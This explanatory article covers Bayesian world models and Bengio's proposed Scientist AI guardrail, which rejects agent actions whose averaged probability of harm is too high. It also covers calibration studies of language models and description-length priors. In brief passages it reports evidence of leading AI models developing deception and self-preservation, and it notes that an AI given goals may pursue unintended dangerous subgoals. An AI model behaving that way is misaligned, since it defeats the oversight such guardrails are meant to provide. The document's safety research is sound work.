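# Bayesian world models that answer with probabilities over theories, and how they measure the risk of an action

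## Holding several theories at once

A Bayesian world model is a computer system that keeps many competing theories of how some part of the world works, gives each one a weight, and answers questions with probabilities that draw on all of them. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman, whose rule for revising probabilities determines how the weights change with new observations. The idea predates the present wave of AI. In 1996 Zio and Apostolakis, two specialists in risk assessment, proposed an "alternate hypotheses" approach to handling uncertainty about models. According to *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025), the analyst gathers a family of possible models and combines their predictions, weighting each by its model's probability.

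The idea is prominent in AI safety mostly because of Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montréal and Turing Award winner. He and his colleagues want to pair a Bayesian world model with an AI agent, a system that plans and acts by itself in pursuit of goals. Before the agent acts, the world model would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and a procedure called a guardrail would reject the action if that estimate exceeded a threshold. Several theories may fit everything anyone has observed and still imply different levels of danger, so Bengio and his colleagues propose estimating the risk without first deciding which theory is true.

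### A tank and three theories

Suppose an AI agent that helps run a chemical plant proposes to raise the pressure in a storage tank. Overnight, the tank's gauge showed a small drop in pressure. The weld may be sound and the drop harmless, since a cool night can cause one. The weld may have a hairline crack. Or the gauge may be faulty, and the true pressure may already be well above the reading.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) defines a theory as a probability distribution over everything the system might observe. The theory that the weld is sound must therefore give the probability that a sound tank shows a drop like last night's. To be useful to a guardrail, a theory must also give the probability of harm from a proposed action. Harm is a yes-or-no event that stands for breaking a given safety requirement. The definition doesn't specify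 the requirement, which for the tank could be "the tank must not rupture".

Each theory's weight before the drop is its prior. Suppose the plant's records justify priors of 0.90 for a sound weld, 0.09 for a hairline crack and 0.01 for a faulty gauge. A general system has no such records, and Bengio and his colleagues would have it favour theories with short descriptions. A theory's likelihood is the probability it gives to the observed data. Suppose a sound tank shows such a drop on one night in ten, a cracked tank on six, and a tank with a faulty gauge on five.

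Bayes' rule combines these numbers. With τ for a theory and D for the data,

P(τ | D) = P(τ) × P(D | τ) ÷ Σ P(τ′) × P(D | τ′)

where the sum runs over all the theories τ′ under consideration. In words: multiply each theory's prior by its likelihood, then divide by the total of these products so that the new weights add up to one. The result is the posterior, the weight a theory has after the data.

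| Theory | Prior | Likelihood of the drop | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Probability of harm if the pressure goes up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound weld | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.604 | 0.001 |
| Hairline crack | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.054 | 0.362 | 0.2 |
| Faulty gauge | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.034 | 0.9 |

The products add up to 0.149, which was the probability of the drop under the three theories combined, before it happened. The crack now has four times its former weight, because such a drop is far more likely with a crack than with a sound weld. A sound weld is still the most probable theory, but only because its prior was large.

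Further observations update the probabilities in the same way. If each theory treats the nights as independent, the likelihoods multiply, and as Bengio and his colleagues point out, the order of the observations doesn't affect the final posterior. A second drop of the same size would raise the probability of the crack to 0.738 and lower that of the sound weld to 0.205, with 0.057 for the faulty gauge.

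### The best theory, or all of them

When the agent asks to raise the pressure, the system could keep the theory with the highest posterior, discard the others, and report the risk under that theory. After a single drop, the most probable theory is that the weld is sound, and the reported risk is 0.001.

The other option is to let every theory answer and to average the answers with the posteriors as weights. Statisticians call the result the posterior predictive; "averaged prediction" is a plainer name. For harm H and a proposed action a,

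P(H | a, D) = Σ P(τ | D) × P(H | a, τ)

For the tank, using the posteriors before rounding, the sound weld contributes 0.0006 to the risk, the crack 0.0725 and the faulty gauge 0.0302. These add up to a weighted average of about 0.103, or roughly one in ten. Both systems use the same gauge data and the same three theories, but their answers differ by a factor of a hundred. Nearly all of the risk comes from the crack and the faulty gauge, which the best-theory system discards even though together they carry almost 40% of the weight.

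The textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) presents a single trained model as a point estimate at the peak of the posterior, which means keeping only the likeliest theory. It calls the entire posterior the more complete Bayesian solution. Ordinary training also tends towards a single explanation, though less deliberately. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues observe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that many explanations often fit the data equally well, and a learner can meet the usual training objectives just as well by putting all its weight on one of them.

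More data may not show which theory is correct. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (February 2024), Bengio drew on the theory of causality, which shows that several causal models can remain consistent with the data even after unlimited passive observation. For example, a log in which pressure and vibration rise together fits both "pressure causes vibration" and "vibration causes pressure", but the two theories predict different results when an agent turns up the pressure. A system that has settled on one theory without reporting the other can be confidently wrong when someone acts on its answer.

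Relying on a single theory can also make an action look riskier than it is. A system that ignores the priors and picks the theory with the highest likelihood would choose the hairline crack and report a risk of 0.2, about twice the average. A system that picks the theory with the highest posterior would report 0.001 at first. After the second drop, the crack has the highest posterior too, so that system's answer jumps to 0.2, while the average moves from 0.103 to 0.199. A single-theory answer depends on a choice the evidence does not support, and a modest amount of new evidence can overturn that choice.

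The same averaging can cover doubt about what people mean by harm. Suppose the safety rule forbids "releases", and it is unclear whether gas escaping through a relief valve counts. A system can weigh both readings instead of committing to one, which might be the one with the loophole. A guardrail can then reject an action that is dangerous under only some of the plausible interpretations, which Bengio and his colleagues count among the main safety advantages of the approach.

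Averaging over theories improves on relying on a single one, but it can still badly understate the risk. The oracle paper illustrates this with a committee of wise members whose theories fit the data equally well. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their forecasts of harm amounts to a vote, which goes wrong if the member who is right is in the minority. In the tank example, if the gauge really is faulty, the probability of harm is 0.9, far above the average of 0.103. Bengio and colleagues therefore go on to derive bounds on the risk from the most alarming theory that remains plausible.

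### Chance within a theory, uncertainty between theories

The risk of 0.103 combines two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose an inspector proves that the weld has a hairline crack. The risk is then 0.2, and the inspector still cannot say whether the tank will rupture. Statisticians call this remaining chance aleatoric uncertainty. The probabilities of 0.604, 0.362 and 0.034 reflect epistemic uncertainty, which here is ignorance about the tank's condition. An ultrasound scan could remove most of it.

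*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) explains that a predictor that commits to one hypothesis can express only aleatoric uncertainty. The best-theory system's 0.001 is the chance of a rupture if the weld is sound, and it does not account for the possibility that the weld is unsound.

A standard way to put numbers on the division uses entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is, from zero bits for a certainty to one bit for a fair coin. The entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate theories' predictions is called mutual information. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives this as the measure of epistemic uncertainty for Bayesian neural networks. For the tank, the averaged prediction has an entropy of about 0.48 bits and the theories'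 own predictions average about 0.28 bits, so roughly 0.20 bits, about two fifths of the total, come from not knowing which theory is right.

The line between the two sorts of uncertainty is less firm than the arithmetic suggests. A coin toss counts as pure chance until someone knows the coin's full physical state, and then much of the chance turns out to have been ignorance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes from this example that the distinction is clear only relative to a chosen model. In the tank example, "hairline crack" can be split into two theories of equal weight, a short crack with a risk of 0.05 and a long one with a risk of 0.35, both making last night's drop equally likely. The averaged risk stays at 0.103 because the two new risks still average 0.2. But some of what had counted as chance is now uncertainty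 between theories, which a scan could reduce.

The average is the same wherever one draws the line, so one cannot tell from the average where the line is. If all three theories had put the risk at 0.103, the system would report the same number as it does now, when they range from 0.001 to 0.9. A scan would waste money in the first case but might prevent an accident in the second. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar criticism of Bayesian averaging, warning that it can smooth away the uncertainty visible in the individual models. The criticism is fair for a system that keeps only the average, but a system that has kept its theories can still report the spread of their estimates.

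### An adviser without goals

The system can do this arithmetic without having goals, which is a large part of its appeal to Bengio. His proposal grew out of his May 2023 post, *AI Scientists*, and a concern about giving AI goals. *Annotated reply to Bengio's "AI Scientists"* quotes a passage from the post that says, roughly, that an AI given goals may form subgoals that nobody intended and that could endanger people. The February 2024 post added the Bayesian part, a posterior over hypotheses and a rule against actions that would be seriously harmful under any plausible hypothesis. The oracle paper followed in August 2024 with definitions and proofs, and Bengio and colleagues published it in 2025 in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

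The February 2025 paper on superintelligent agents gave the fullest description of the system and a plan for building it under the name Scientist AI. The system has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses the weighted theories to give the probability of an answer to a question. The paper describes the system as designed "for understanding rather than pursuing goals". In June 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to develop it. LawZero (2025) said it was founded in response to evidence that leading AI models were developing dangerous behaviours, including deception and self-preservation. According to LawZero (2026), Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding for the organisation in September 2026.

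Bengio's own comparison is with a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one. He gave the motive in an interview with 80,000 Hours: "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* has an example that shows the connection between honesty and goals. A footballer at the World Cup who wants above all to predict the results correctly can forecast that his own team will lose, and then play badly. He has a stake in the forecast and can influence the match. At the plant, the corresponding danger is an adviser whose training rewarded it for keeping production up, because such training would favour low estimates of risk, whatever the state of the weld.

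The central requirement of *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is that the effects of the system's answers on the world must never serve as a training signal. The system may predict consequences, including those of its own answers, but training must not favour one consequence over another. The paper calls such a predictor "disinterested" and argues, with a theorem that rests on several assumptions, that this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

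An adviser without goals can still become part of something that has them. The 2025 paper concedes that a user could repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do to reach some goal, act on the answers, and feed back the results. An honest answer can also be wrong, because Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest if the prior, the model class and the data determine it, without regard to its effects. If the plant's records had badly understated the chance of a faulty gauge, the system would honestly report a figure that was too low.

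## What an answer from such a system contains

### A statement, a context and a number

Every question to the system consists of a statement y, which must be true or false, and a context x, which the system takes as given. The system returns an estimate of P(y | x, D), the probability that y is true given the context and the data D. For the tank's risk figure, x is "the agent raises the pressure" and y is "the tank ruptures within a day".

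In their 2026 paper on honesty, Bengio and colleagues attach a variable to every statement that describes a definite property of the world. This statement-variable is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" qualifies, although nobody knows its value yet. "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" don't qualify, but adding a speaker makes either one usable, since whether Yoshua prefers red to other colours is a matter of fact. Users can also negate statements or join them with "and", so one question can cover both the weld and the gauge.

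The network may produce the number in one step, or it may average over hidden statements that a second component, the Explainer, proposes. A guardrail around the system can also withhold the answer.

Averaging over both readings of an ambiguous word, such as "releases", can give a probability that is right for neither. For example, if "fail" could mean a rupture, with a probability of 0.103, or any leak at all, with a probability of 0.4, equal weights give about 0.25.

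### From "why?" to a list of explanations

The system has to turn a question like "Why did the pressure drop?" into statements that can be true or false. In the 2025 plan for the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues describe a system that learns to generate explanations for events, together with their estimated probabilities. For last night's drop, such a system would assign a probability of 0.604 to a sound weld and a cool night, 0.362 to a hairline crack and 0.034 to a faulty gauge.

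These three numbers add up to one because the example assumes that exactly one of the theories holds. Explanations in ordinary language rarely exclude each other. For example, a faulty gauge might have let the true pressure climb until the weld cracked. If half of the faulty gauge's 0.034 belongs to such cases, the probability of a crack is 0.379 and that of a faulty gauge is still 0.034. Adding them gives 0.413, but the probability of at least one defect is 0.396, because the sum counts the overlap twice. Rescaling such a list until it adds up to one would also be a mistake. The safe procedure is to ask about each explanation separately, and then about the combinations that matter.

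A list that leaves out the right explanation is harder to deal with. With the three theories above, the probability that none of them is right is exactly zero, and no amount of data can change that. Suppose an engineer remembers that a relief valve sometimes fails to close. She moves 0.01 of the prior from the sound weld to the valve, and estimates that an open valve would cause such a drop on nine nights in ten. The valve's posterior is then 0.057, and the crack's falls from 0.362 to 0.344. These changes involve no new measurements. The first list had spread the valve's share over the other explanations.

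An entry for "something else" would help, but it is hard to assign it a probability. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the drop under each theory, and "something else" doesn't imply one.

### What somebody said and what is true

Most of the training data available to a general system is text, which is full of mistakes, sales talk and lies. Bengio and colleagues therefore require every training record to take one of two forms. A factual observation records a direct measurement, a program's output or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, along with the venue and date. Ordinary documents count as communication acts by default.

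One example comes from the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. It is true that the society stated this, but the claim itself is a hidden variable, and the system has to estimate its probability from everything else it has seen. At the plant, "the shift report states that the weld passed inspection" and "the weld passed inspection" are likewise separate variables, and a guardrail needs the probability of the second. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that users can only ask an ordinary language model what a person would say, even if they specify which sort of person.

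In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". If a language model were trained on the raw text, each copy would make it more likely to repeat the sentence. In the two-form data, each copy is instead evidence about the people who write such things.

Suppose ten shift reports state that the tank's weld passed an inspection in March, but nobody inspected it. One clerk filled in the line out of habit and the other nine copied him. The system starts at even odds that the weld passed an inspection. A report contains the line with probability 0.9 if the weld passed and 0.3 if it did not, so one report raises the probability that it passed to 0.75.

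If the system treats the ten reports as independent, each multiplies the odds by three, and they reach 59,049 to one. If it gives equal prior weight to the theory that the later reports copy the first, the odds are

(½ × 0.9¹⁰ + ½ × 0.9) ÷ (½ × 0.3¹⁰ + ½ × 0.3) ≈ 4.2

which is a probability of 0.81. Ten copies have added little to what one report showed.

Then the automatic log on the plant's ultrasound scanner turns out to have no entry for March. Suppose a real inspection would leave the log empty only 2% of the time. The probability given by the system that allowed for copying drops to 0.077, while the probability given by the system that treated the reports as independent stays at 0.999.

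The system can make this correction because the data records the false claim as an assertion, not as a fact. The correction comes from a theory of how reports get written and a measurement that doesn't depend on those reports. Without the scanner's log, the system would have stayed at 0.81, which would have been wrong even though it fit the remaining evidence.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the system's records can stay neutral on moral questions, because nobody disputes whether a given person said "torture is wrong", whatever they think about the truth of moral claims. This is their reply to critics who might say that the scheme takes sides in philosophy by treating contested claims as true or false. They say they can't guarantee that the system would converge on moral truth, and they limit their accuracy argument to claims that have a definite truth value.

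### Will the factual form generalise?

Outside mathematics and the formal sciences, nearly all the training text would consist of assertions, so the factual form would appear mostly in a few technical fields. But users would also ask the system factual questions about history, politics or a company's intentions, and it might have no reliable way to answer them.

Bengio and colleagues respond with a requirement on training. Whenever a record states that someone asserted X, the hidden statements the system uses to explain the record must include "X is true". The network then has to give X a probability even in a field where nobody has measured anything, and training adjusts that probability according to how well it helps explain the records. Scientific data, replicated measurements and proofs would train the factual form directly.

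This ensures that the network is trained on the factual form, but it doesn't determine what the network takes that form to mean. "X is true" might come to mean "most people would say X", which also explains many assertions. The authors respond that a single fact can explain measurements, translations, contradictions and reports from many unrelated sources, while a distorted meaning would fit some of these and conflict with others. Because language is compositional, they expect the correct meaning to carry over to new statements.

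The argument is reasonable where measurements exist that could contradict a claim. It is weaker for subjects such as people's intentions, where the evidence is almost entirely what people say. The paper treats these points as assumptions that need empirical support. It suggests testing them by asking about the same claim in both forms, checking that the answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, or trying the factual form on topics that the training data covered only through assertions.

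Nobody can run those tests on the full design yet, because the paper gives requirements but no completed algorithm for sorting raw text into the two forms. A false sentence labeled as factual would enter the calculation as a certainty, so the paper recommends quality checks on the data and more cautious answers where errors are likely. It also specifies that the system should not start from an existing language model, though it describes experiments that do so as useful evidence.

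### Numbers that resemble a posterior

Existing language models already produce numbers that people read as probabilities of truth. The most basic is the probability of the next token, a word or piece of a word. After "the weld on the tank is", a model might give "sound" a probability of 0.5. This is an estimate of how the text continues, so it depends on how people write about welds, and the model has to divide the probability among "sound", "intact", "fine" and every other way of saying the same thing. In the terms of Bengio and colleagues, it corresponds to the statement "the next word is 'sound'" rather than "the weld is sound".

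*Everything Is Prediction* gives next-token prediction a Bayesian interpretation. If the training text came from a mixture of hidden concepts, then predicting the next word well means working out how likely each concept is to have produced the prompt and averaging over the concepts. But real models only partly pass the tests this interpretation implies. For instance, reordering the examples in a prompt can change their predictions, even though the order should make no difference.

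A model can also favour a wrong answer because the wording is common. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* applies Bayes' rule to rot-13, a simple cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. Each input has only one correct output, so how common that output is in ordinary text shouldn't matter. But a model with imperfect estimates of the cipher will still lean towards the more common sentence.

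A user can instead ask the model to state its confidence. The reply is more generated text, and ordinary training does not force it to match whatever the model has computed about its own accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one direction in the network's internal activity carried well-calibrated information about whether an answer was correct, while another governed the stated confidence. The two directions were almost at right angles, and so nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean they coincide.

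Another common method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. These counts estimate the posterior only if each answer is sampled from it. A system that drew a theory of the tank at random each time, according to the posterior weights, would name the crack in about 36% of its answers. If the system had instead settled on the theory that the weld is sound, it would give the same answer every time, and that agreement would show that the system is consistent but would not be evidence about the weld.

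### Scoring a probability

Checking a forecast of 0.103 takes a long record of forecasts, because one rupture or one uneventful day can't show whether it was right. A forecaster is calibrated if the things it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it gives. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers group the answers by stated confidence, measure the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result depends somewhat on how they choose the groups.

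A proper scoring rule scores each forecast separately, in such a way that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting the probability it actually holds. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster's real probability for a crack is 0.7. If it reports 0.7, it expects

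0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

If a forecaster's real probability is 0.7, overstating it as 0.9 or understating it as 0.5 gives an expected score of 0.25. In general, with a real probability p and a report r, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when r = p.

The penalty must square the difference between forecast and outcome, because using the plain distance would train the system to exaggerate its confidence. If the system believed an event had a probability of 0.7, its expected penalty under plain distance would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting complete certainty.

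*Everything Is Prediction* points out that the standard training loss for language models is already a proper scoring rule, but it scores forecasts of the next token. So a model trained on a thousand copies of a false claim gets a good score for predicting the next copy.

A system can be calibrated without being useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the standard counterexample of a model that always states a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an agent at the plant proposes 1,000 actions, 100 of which would do harm. An adviser that assigns every action a 0.10 probability of harm is perfectly calibrated, but a guardrail relying on it would have to block everything or nothing. A second adviser assigns 0.46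 to 200 of the actions, of which 92 are harmful, and 0.01 to the other 800, of which 8 are harmful. It is also calibrated, and it places most of the harmful actions in the higher-risk group. It has a better Brier score too, at about 0.058 compared with 0.090 for the first adviser.

### How well language models are calibrated

Language models are the nearest thing to the system Bengio and his colleagues propose that anyone can test at scale. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and gave the correct answer 79% of the time. Like people, they were most overconfident on difficult questions and tended to be underconfident on easy ones.

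The researchers built one question set, LifeEval, so that they would know the true probability that each answer is correct. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model then guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the correct probability for any guess. On the hardest version, with a one-year margin, the models gave a probability of 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%.

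Models that reason at length before answering had an average calibration error of 0.037 on this test, against 0.150 for ordinary chat models. Their guesses were hardly more accurate, so the improvement came mainly from judging the odds better. The chat models also adjusted their confidence far less to difficulty. That would be a serious weakness in a guardrail, because the proposals that most need a reliable probability are likely to be unfamiliar.

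For ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training. Some need careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others ask for a particular word in a well-known book, or something a model has almost no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered every question three times and stated their confidence.

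Someone who guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence can expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models did worse than that, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, at 0.103. That is about level with the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. The Brier score depends on knowledge as well as calibration, so part of the gap between models reflects how many answers they knew. Companies have released newer models since both studies.

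Training can make a model's stated confidence more reliable. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), researchers rewarded justified confidence and penalised confident mistakes. After training, the model expressed low confidence in most of its remaining errors, and its reasoning was no less accurate. They think the model already had the relevant signal and that training improved how it put that signal into words.

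### Do they update as Bayes' rule requires?

A model can be well calibrated on isolated questions and still handle new evidence badly. Qiu, Sha and colleagues tested this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) with a simulated travel desk. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. Users differ in how they weigh departure time, duration, stops and price. There are 624 possible sets of preferences, few enough for a program called the Bayesian Assistant to calculate the exact posterior after every round. It picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

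The language models learned far less from the same evidence. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45% to 51%, and the smaller Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, barely above the 33% expected by chance. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor extending the test to 30 rounds helped much. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* notes that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

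Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the models on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including the many wrong ones it made in early rounds. They call this Bayesian teaching. Gemma now scored 57% after one round and 76% after five. A second copy, which learned from the users' actual choices, reached only 61%. The Assistant was the better teacher despite its errors because its early guesses reflected the evidence available at that point, whereas getting the correct answer that early is partly luck.

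The skill also carried over to other tasks. Gemma's final accuracy in recommending hotels rose from 37% to 66%, though it had not been trained on hotels, and its accuracy on a shopping task with real products rose from 54% to 73%.

A model could make good choices without holding anything like a posterior. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same trained models hold one. Gemma with Bayesian teaching agreed with the best Bayesian choice 84% of the time, against 69% for the copy trained on correct answers, and reordering the evidence did not significantly affect either model. The researchers could read approximate probabilities for the user's preferences from the middle layers of both networks. When they altered these internal probabilities, the recommendations of the model with Bayesian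 teaching shifted partway in the expected direction. The copy trained on correct answers held more information about the user than its recommendations reflected.

Bayesian teaching needs a teacher that can calculate the posterior, at least on the practice task. A program can do this for flights by checking all 624 sets of preferences, but for a real tank, someone must first decide which theories to include and how much weight to give each before any data arrive.

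## How the prior is set, and what known physics adds

The priors for the tank came from plant records. A general system has no such records, so Bengio and colleagues would assign higher priors to theories that take fewer bits to write down.

### Halving the weight with every bit

A bit is one binary digit, 0 or 1. If a theory's shortest description in some chosen language takes L bits, its prior is proportional to

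2^(−L)

so every extra bit halves the weight. Bengio suggested this formula in his February 2024 post. A 20-bit theory gets a weight of about one in a million, and a 30-bit theory about one in a billion. Only the ratio matters once Bayes' rule has divided by the total, and the ratio is 2^10, or 1,024 to 1.

One reason for halving the weight with each extra bit is that fair coin tosses, with heads for 1 and tails for 0, produce any particular string of L bits with probability 2^(−L). The weights also have to add up to a finite total, which they do if no description is the beginning of another. Without that condition, all 2^L strings of length L could count as descriptions, so each length would contribute a total weight of one and the sum over all lengths would grow without limit.

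Enough evidence can overturn the preference for short theories, and the amount needed can be calculated. The 30-bit theory becomes more probable than the 20-bit one once the data are more than 1,024 times as likely under the longer theory. Suppose a drop in pressure is six times as likely with a hairline crack as with a sound weld. If the crack theory took 30 bits and the sound-weld theory took 20, four drops would be enough, since 6^4 = 1,296.

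The plant's priors of 0.90 for a sound weld and 0.09 for a crack differ by 3.3 bits, but there is no reason to expect the two phrases to differ in length by that amount. In a general system, the plant's records would be part of the data. The description-length prior would apply to theories about how often welds crack, and updating on the records would then raise the probability of some of these theories relative to others.

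### Solomonoff's universal prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed priors of this kind in 1964, and Leonid Levin made the mathematics rigorous a few years later, according to Sterkenburg (2026), *Solomonoff Induction*. The data are a string of 0s and 1s, and the theories are computer programs that print such strings. Each program has a weight of 2^(−length), and the prior probability of a string is the total weight of all the programs whose output begins with it, leaving out any that merely extend another. A string can therefore gain probability by having a short program or by having many programs, as Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*.

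The scheme comes with a guarantee. Let M(x) be the probability that the weighted average of all the theories gives to the data x, and μ(x) the probability that one particular theory of length L gives to them. Since that theory is one of the terms in the sum,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−L) × μ(x)

The log loss of a forecast is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, and one quarter gives two. Taking logarithms of the inequality shows that the average's total loss exceeds the single theory's by at most L bits, however much data comes in. If a 20-bit theory is true, using the average in its place adds at most 20 bits to the total loss.

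With enough data, the predictions of the average also become accurate, but only if the observations come from a process that a computer could in principle calculate (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025). Sterkenburg notes that this condition is itself an assumption about nature that is hard to evaluate.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff's full calculation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the essential argument in 1963. Suppose a program eventually learned to predict every sequence a computer can generate. Someone could write a second program that runs the first and always prints a digit the first considered at most 50% likely. The first program would never learn to predict the second's output, which contradicts the supposition. Any system we can build therefore only approximates Solomonoff's ideal and lacks some of its guarantees.

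### Short in which language?

A theory's length depends on the language it is written in. *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013) gives the usual argument that the choice of language matters little. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it first reads a translating program, so changing the language can add no more than the translator's length to any description. But a 100-bit translator still allows a theory's weight to change by a factor of up to 2^100.

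The choice of language can decide a guardrail's answer. One theory might say that the gauge is accurate, and another that it is accurate up to the highest pressure ever recorded but reads too low above that. Both fit every past reading equally well. The second theory is longer in ordinary English, but it would be the shorter of the two in a language with a single word for "accurate up to the record and low above it". Neth makes this point with strings of zeros that may or may not turn into ones. He argues that nothing in Solomonoff's framework picks out the natural language over the odd one.

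Defenders of the framework reply that Solomonoff priors built on different languages converge as data accumulate. Neth accepts this but shows that computable approximations to them do not always converge. Solomonoff priors themselves cannot be computed, so defenders must give up the guarantee of convergence to get priors that a machine can use.

The other response is to choose the language deliberately. The 2013 paper recommends this as a way to build in prior knowledge and reduce the training data a system needs. In his 2024 post, Bengio notes that a theory people already know could be described very briefly by its place in an encyclopedia. An index into a million entries takes about 20 bits, whereas a new theory has to be spelled out. Discredited theories have entries too, so they get the same short descriptions, and evidence is then needed to rule them out. Bengio and colleagues still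 listed the choice of language as an open question in 2025.

### Three ways to add a known law

A system shouldn't have to relearn known physics at every plant. In a sealed tank of fixed volume, for example, the pressure of the gas is roughly proportional to its absolute temperature. If the gas cools overnight from 20 to 10 degrees Celsius, its pressure should fall by about 3.4%. A theory in which the pressure fell by 10%, with no leak and a working gauge, contradicts this relationship.

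The strictest option is to give every such theory a prior of zero, which excludes it. A milder option is to multiply its prior by a penalty, say 2^(−20), which makes the prior about a million times smaller.

The designers can also build the law into the language. A theory then needs to include only the temperature, because the pressure follows from the law without extra bits. A theory that departs from the law needs extra bits to describe each exception. If an exception takes 10 bits, one exception divides the prior by 1,024 and three divide it by about a billion. The penalty grows with the number of violations, and nobody has to set its size by hand.

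Astronomers used a strict prior, allowing only theories that obey general relativity, to analyze the first gravitational waves the LIGO detectors recorded, in September 2015. General relativity predicts the shape of the wave from two merging black holes, given their masses, spins, distance and orientation. The researchers put priors on those quantities, calculated the predicted waves, and used Bayes' rule to compare them with the noisy signal. The posterior put the masses at about 36 and 29 times that of the Sun, give or take four or five. The distance remained much less certain, between roughly 0.75 and 1.9 billion light years. Because the prior excluded alternatives to relativity, the data could not have counted against it. The researchers ran separate tests that allowed departures from relativity.

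In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues require a prior above zero for every causal model in the class they consider, and suggest a prior that favours short descriptions. Building a known physical law into the language used to describe the models suits that design better than banning models that break the law, because a ban would give those models a prior of zero. The class itself, however, excludes models in which a cause comes later than its effect.

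### Why a zero is permanent

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so for a theory τ with a prior of zero

P(τ | D) = 0 × P(D | τ) ÷ P(D) = 0

for any data D that the remaining theories allow. Better evidence makes the likelihood larger, and the product is still zero.

Suppose the engineers at the plant give the faulty-gauge theory a prior of zero because that model of gauge has never failed. After last night's drop, the sound weld has a posterior of 0.625 and the crack 0.375, and the averaged risk of raising the pressure is 0.076, down from 0.103. A technician then brings a portable gauge, which disagrees with the fixed one three times in a row. If each disagreement is 100 times more likely when the fixed gauge is faulty, the three together multiply the odds of a fault by a million, enough to bring a theory that started at odds of one to a million up to even odds. But the excluded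 theory stays at zero, so the system has to attribute the disagreements to chance.

A theory that contradicts itself can be safely excluded, since no observation could have supported it. Excluding theories becomes dangerous when the rule they break holds only nearly always, or only under familiar conditions. For example, real gases depart from the proportionality of pressure and temperature at high pressure. A system that excluded every theory allowing such departures would have ruled out the truth in the very conditions the agent proposes to create.

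A likelihood of zero eliminates a theory as permanently as a prior of zero does. If the sound-weld theory required the gauge to read exactly what the gas law implies, a single reading disturbed by electrical noise would rule it out. A law therefore needs a theory of measurement error before anyone compares it with readings.

### What the laws leave open

None of the three theories of the tank breaks a law of physics. Steel can crack, gauges can drift, and a cool night lowers the pressure in a sound tank. Physics can improve the estimates of how likely such a drop is under each theory and how much pressure a tank with a crack of a given length can bear. The laws alone don't determine which theory is true of this tank. That depends on how the welder worked, on impurities in the steel, and on whether an operator will open the wrong valve next week.

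The laws may also be of little use for calculation, even when they apply exactly. Bengio's 2024 post gives the example of quantum physics, whose laws are short to write down but which nobody can solve exactly for more than a few atoms. Chemists, and engineers working with steel, instead use approximations fitted to larger-scale data. These approximations have their own errors, which a prior based on the exact laws would not account for.

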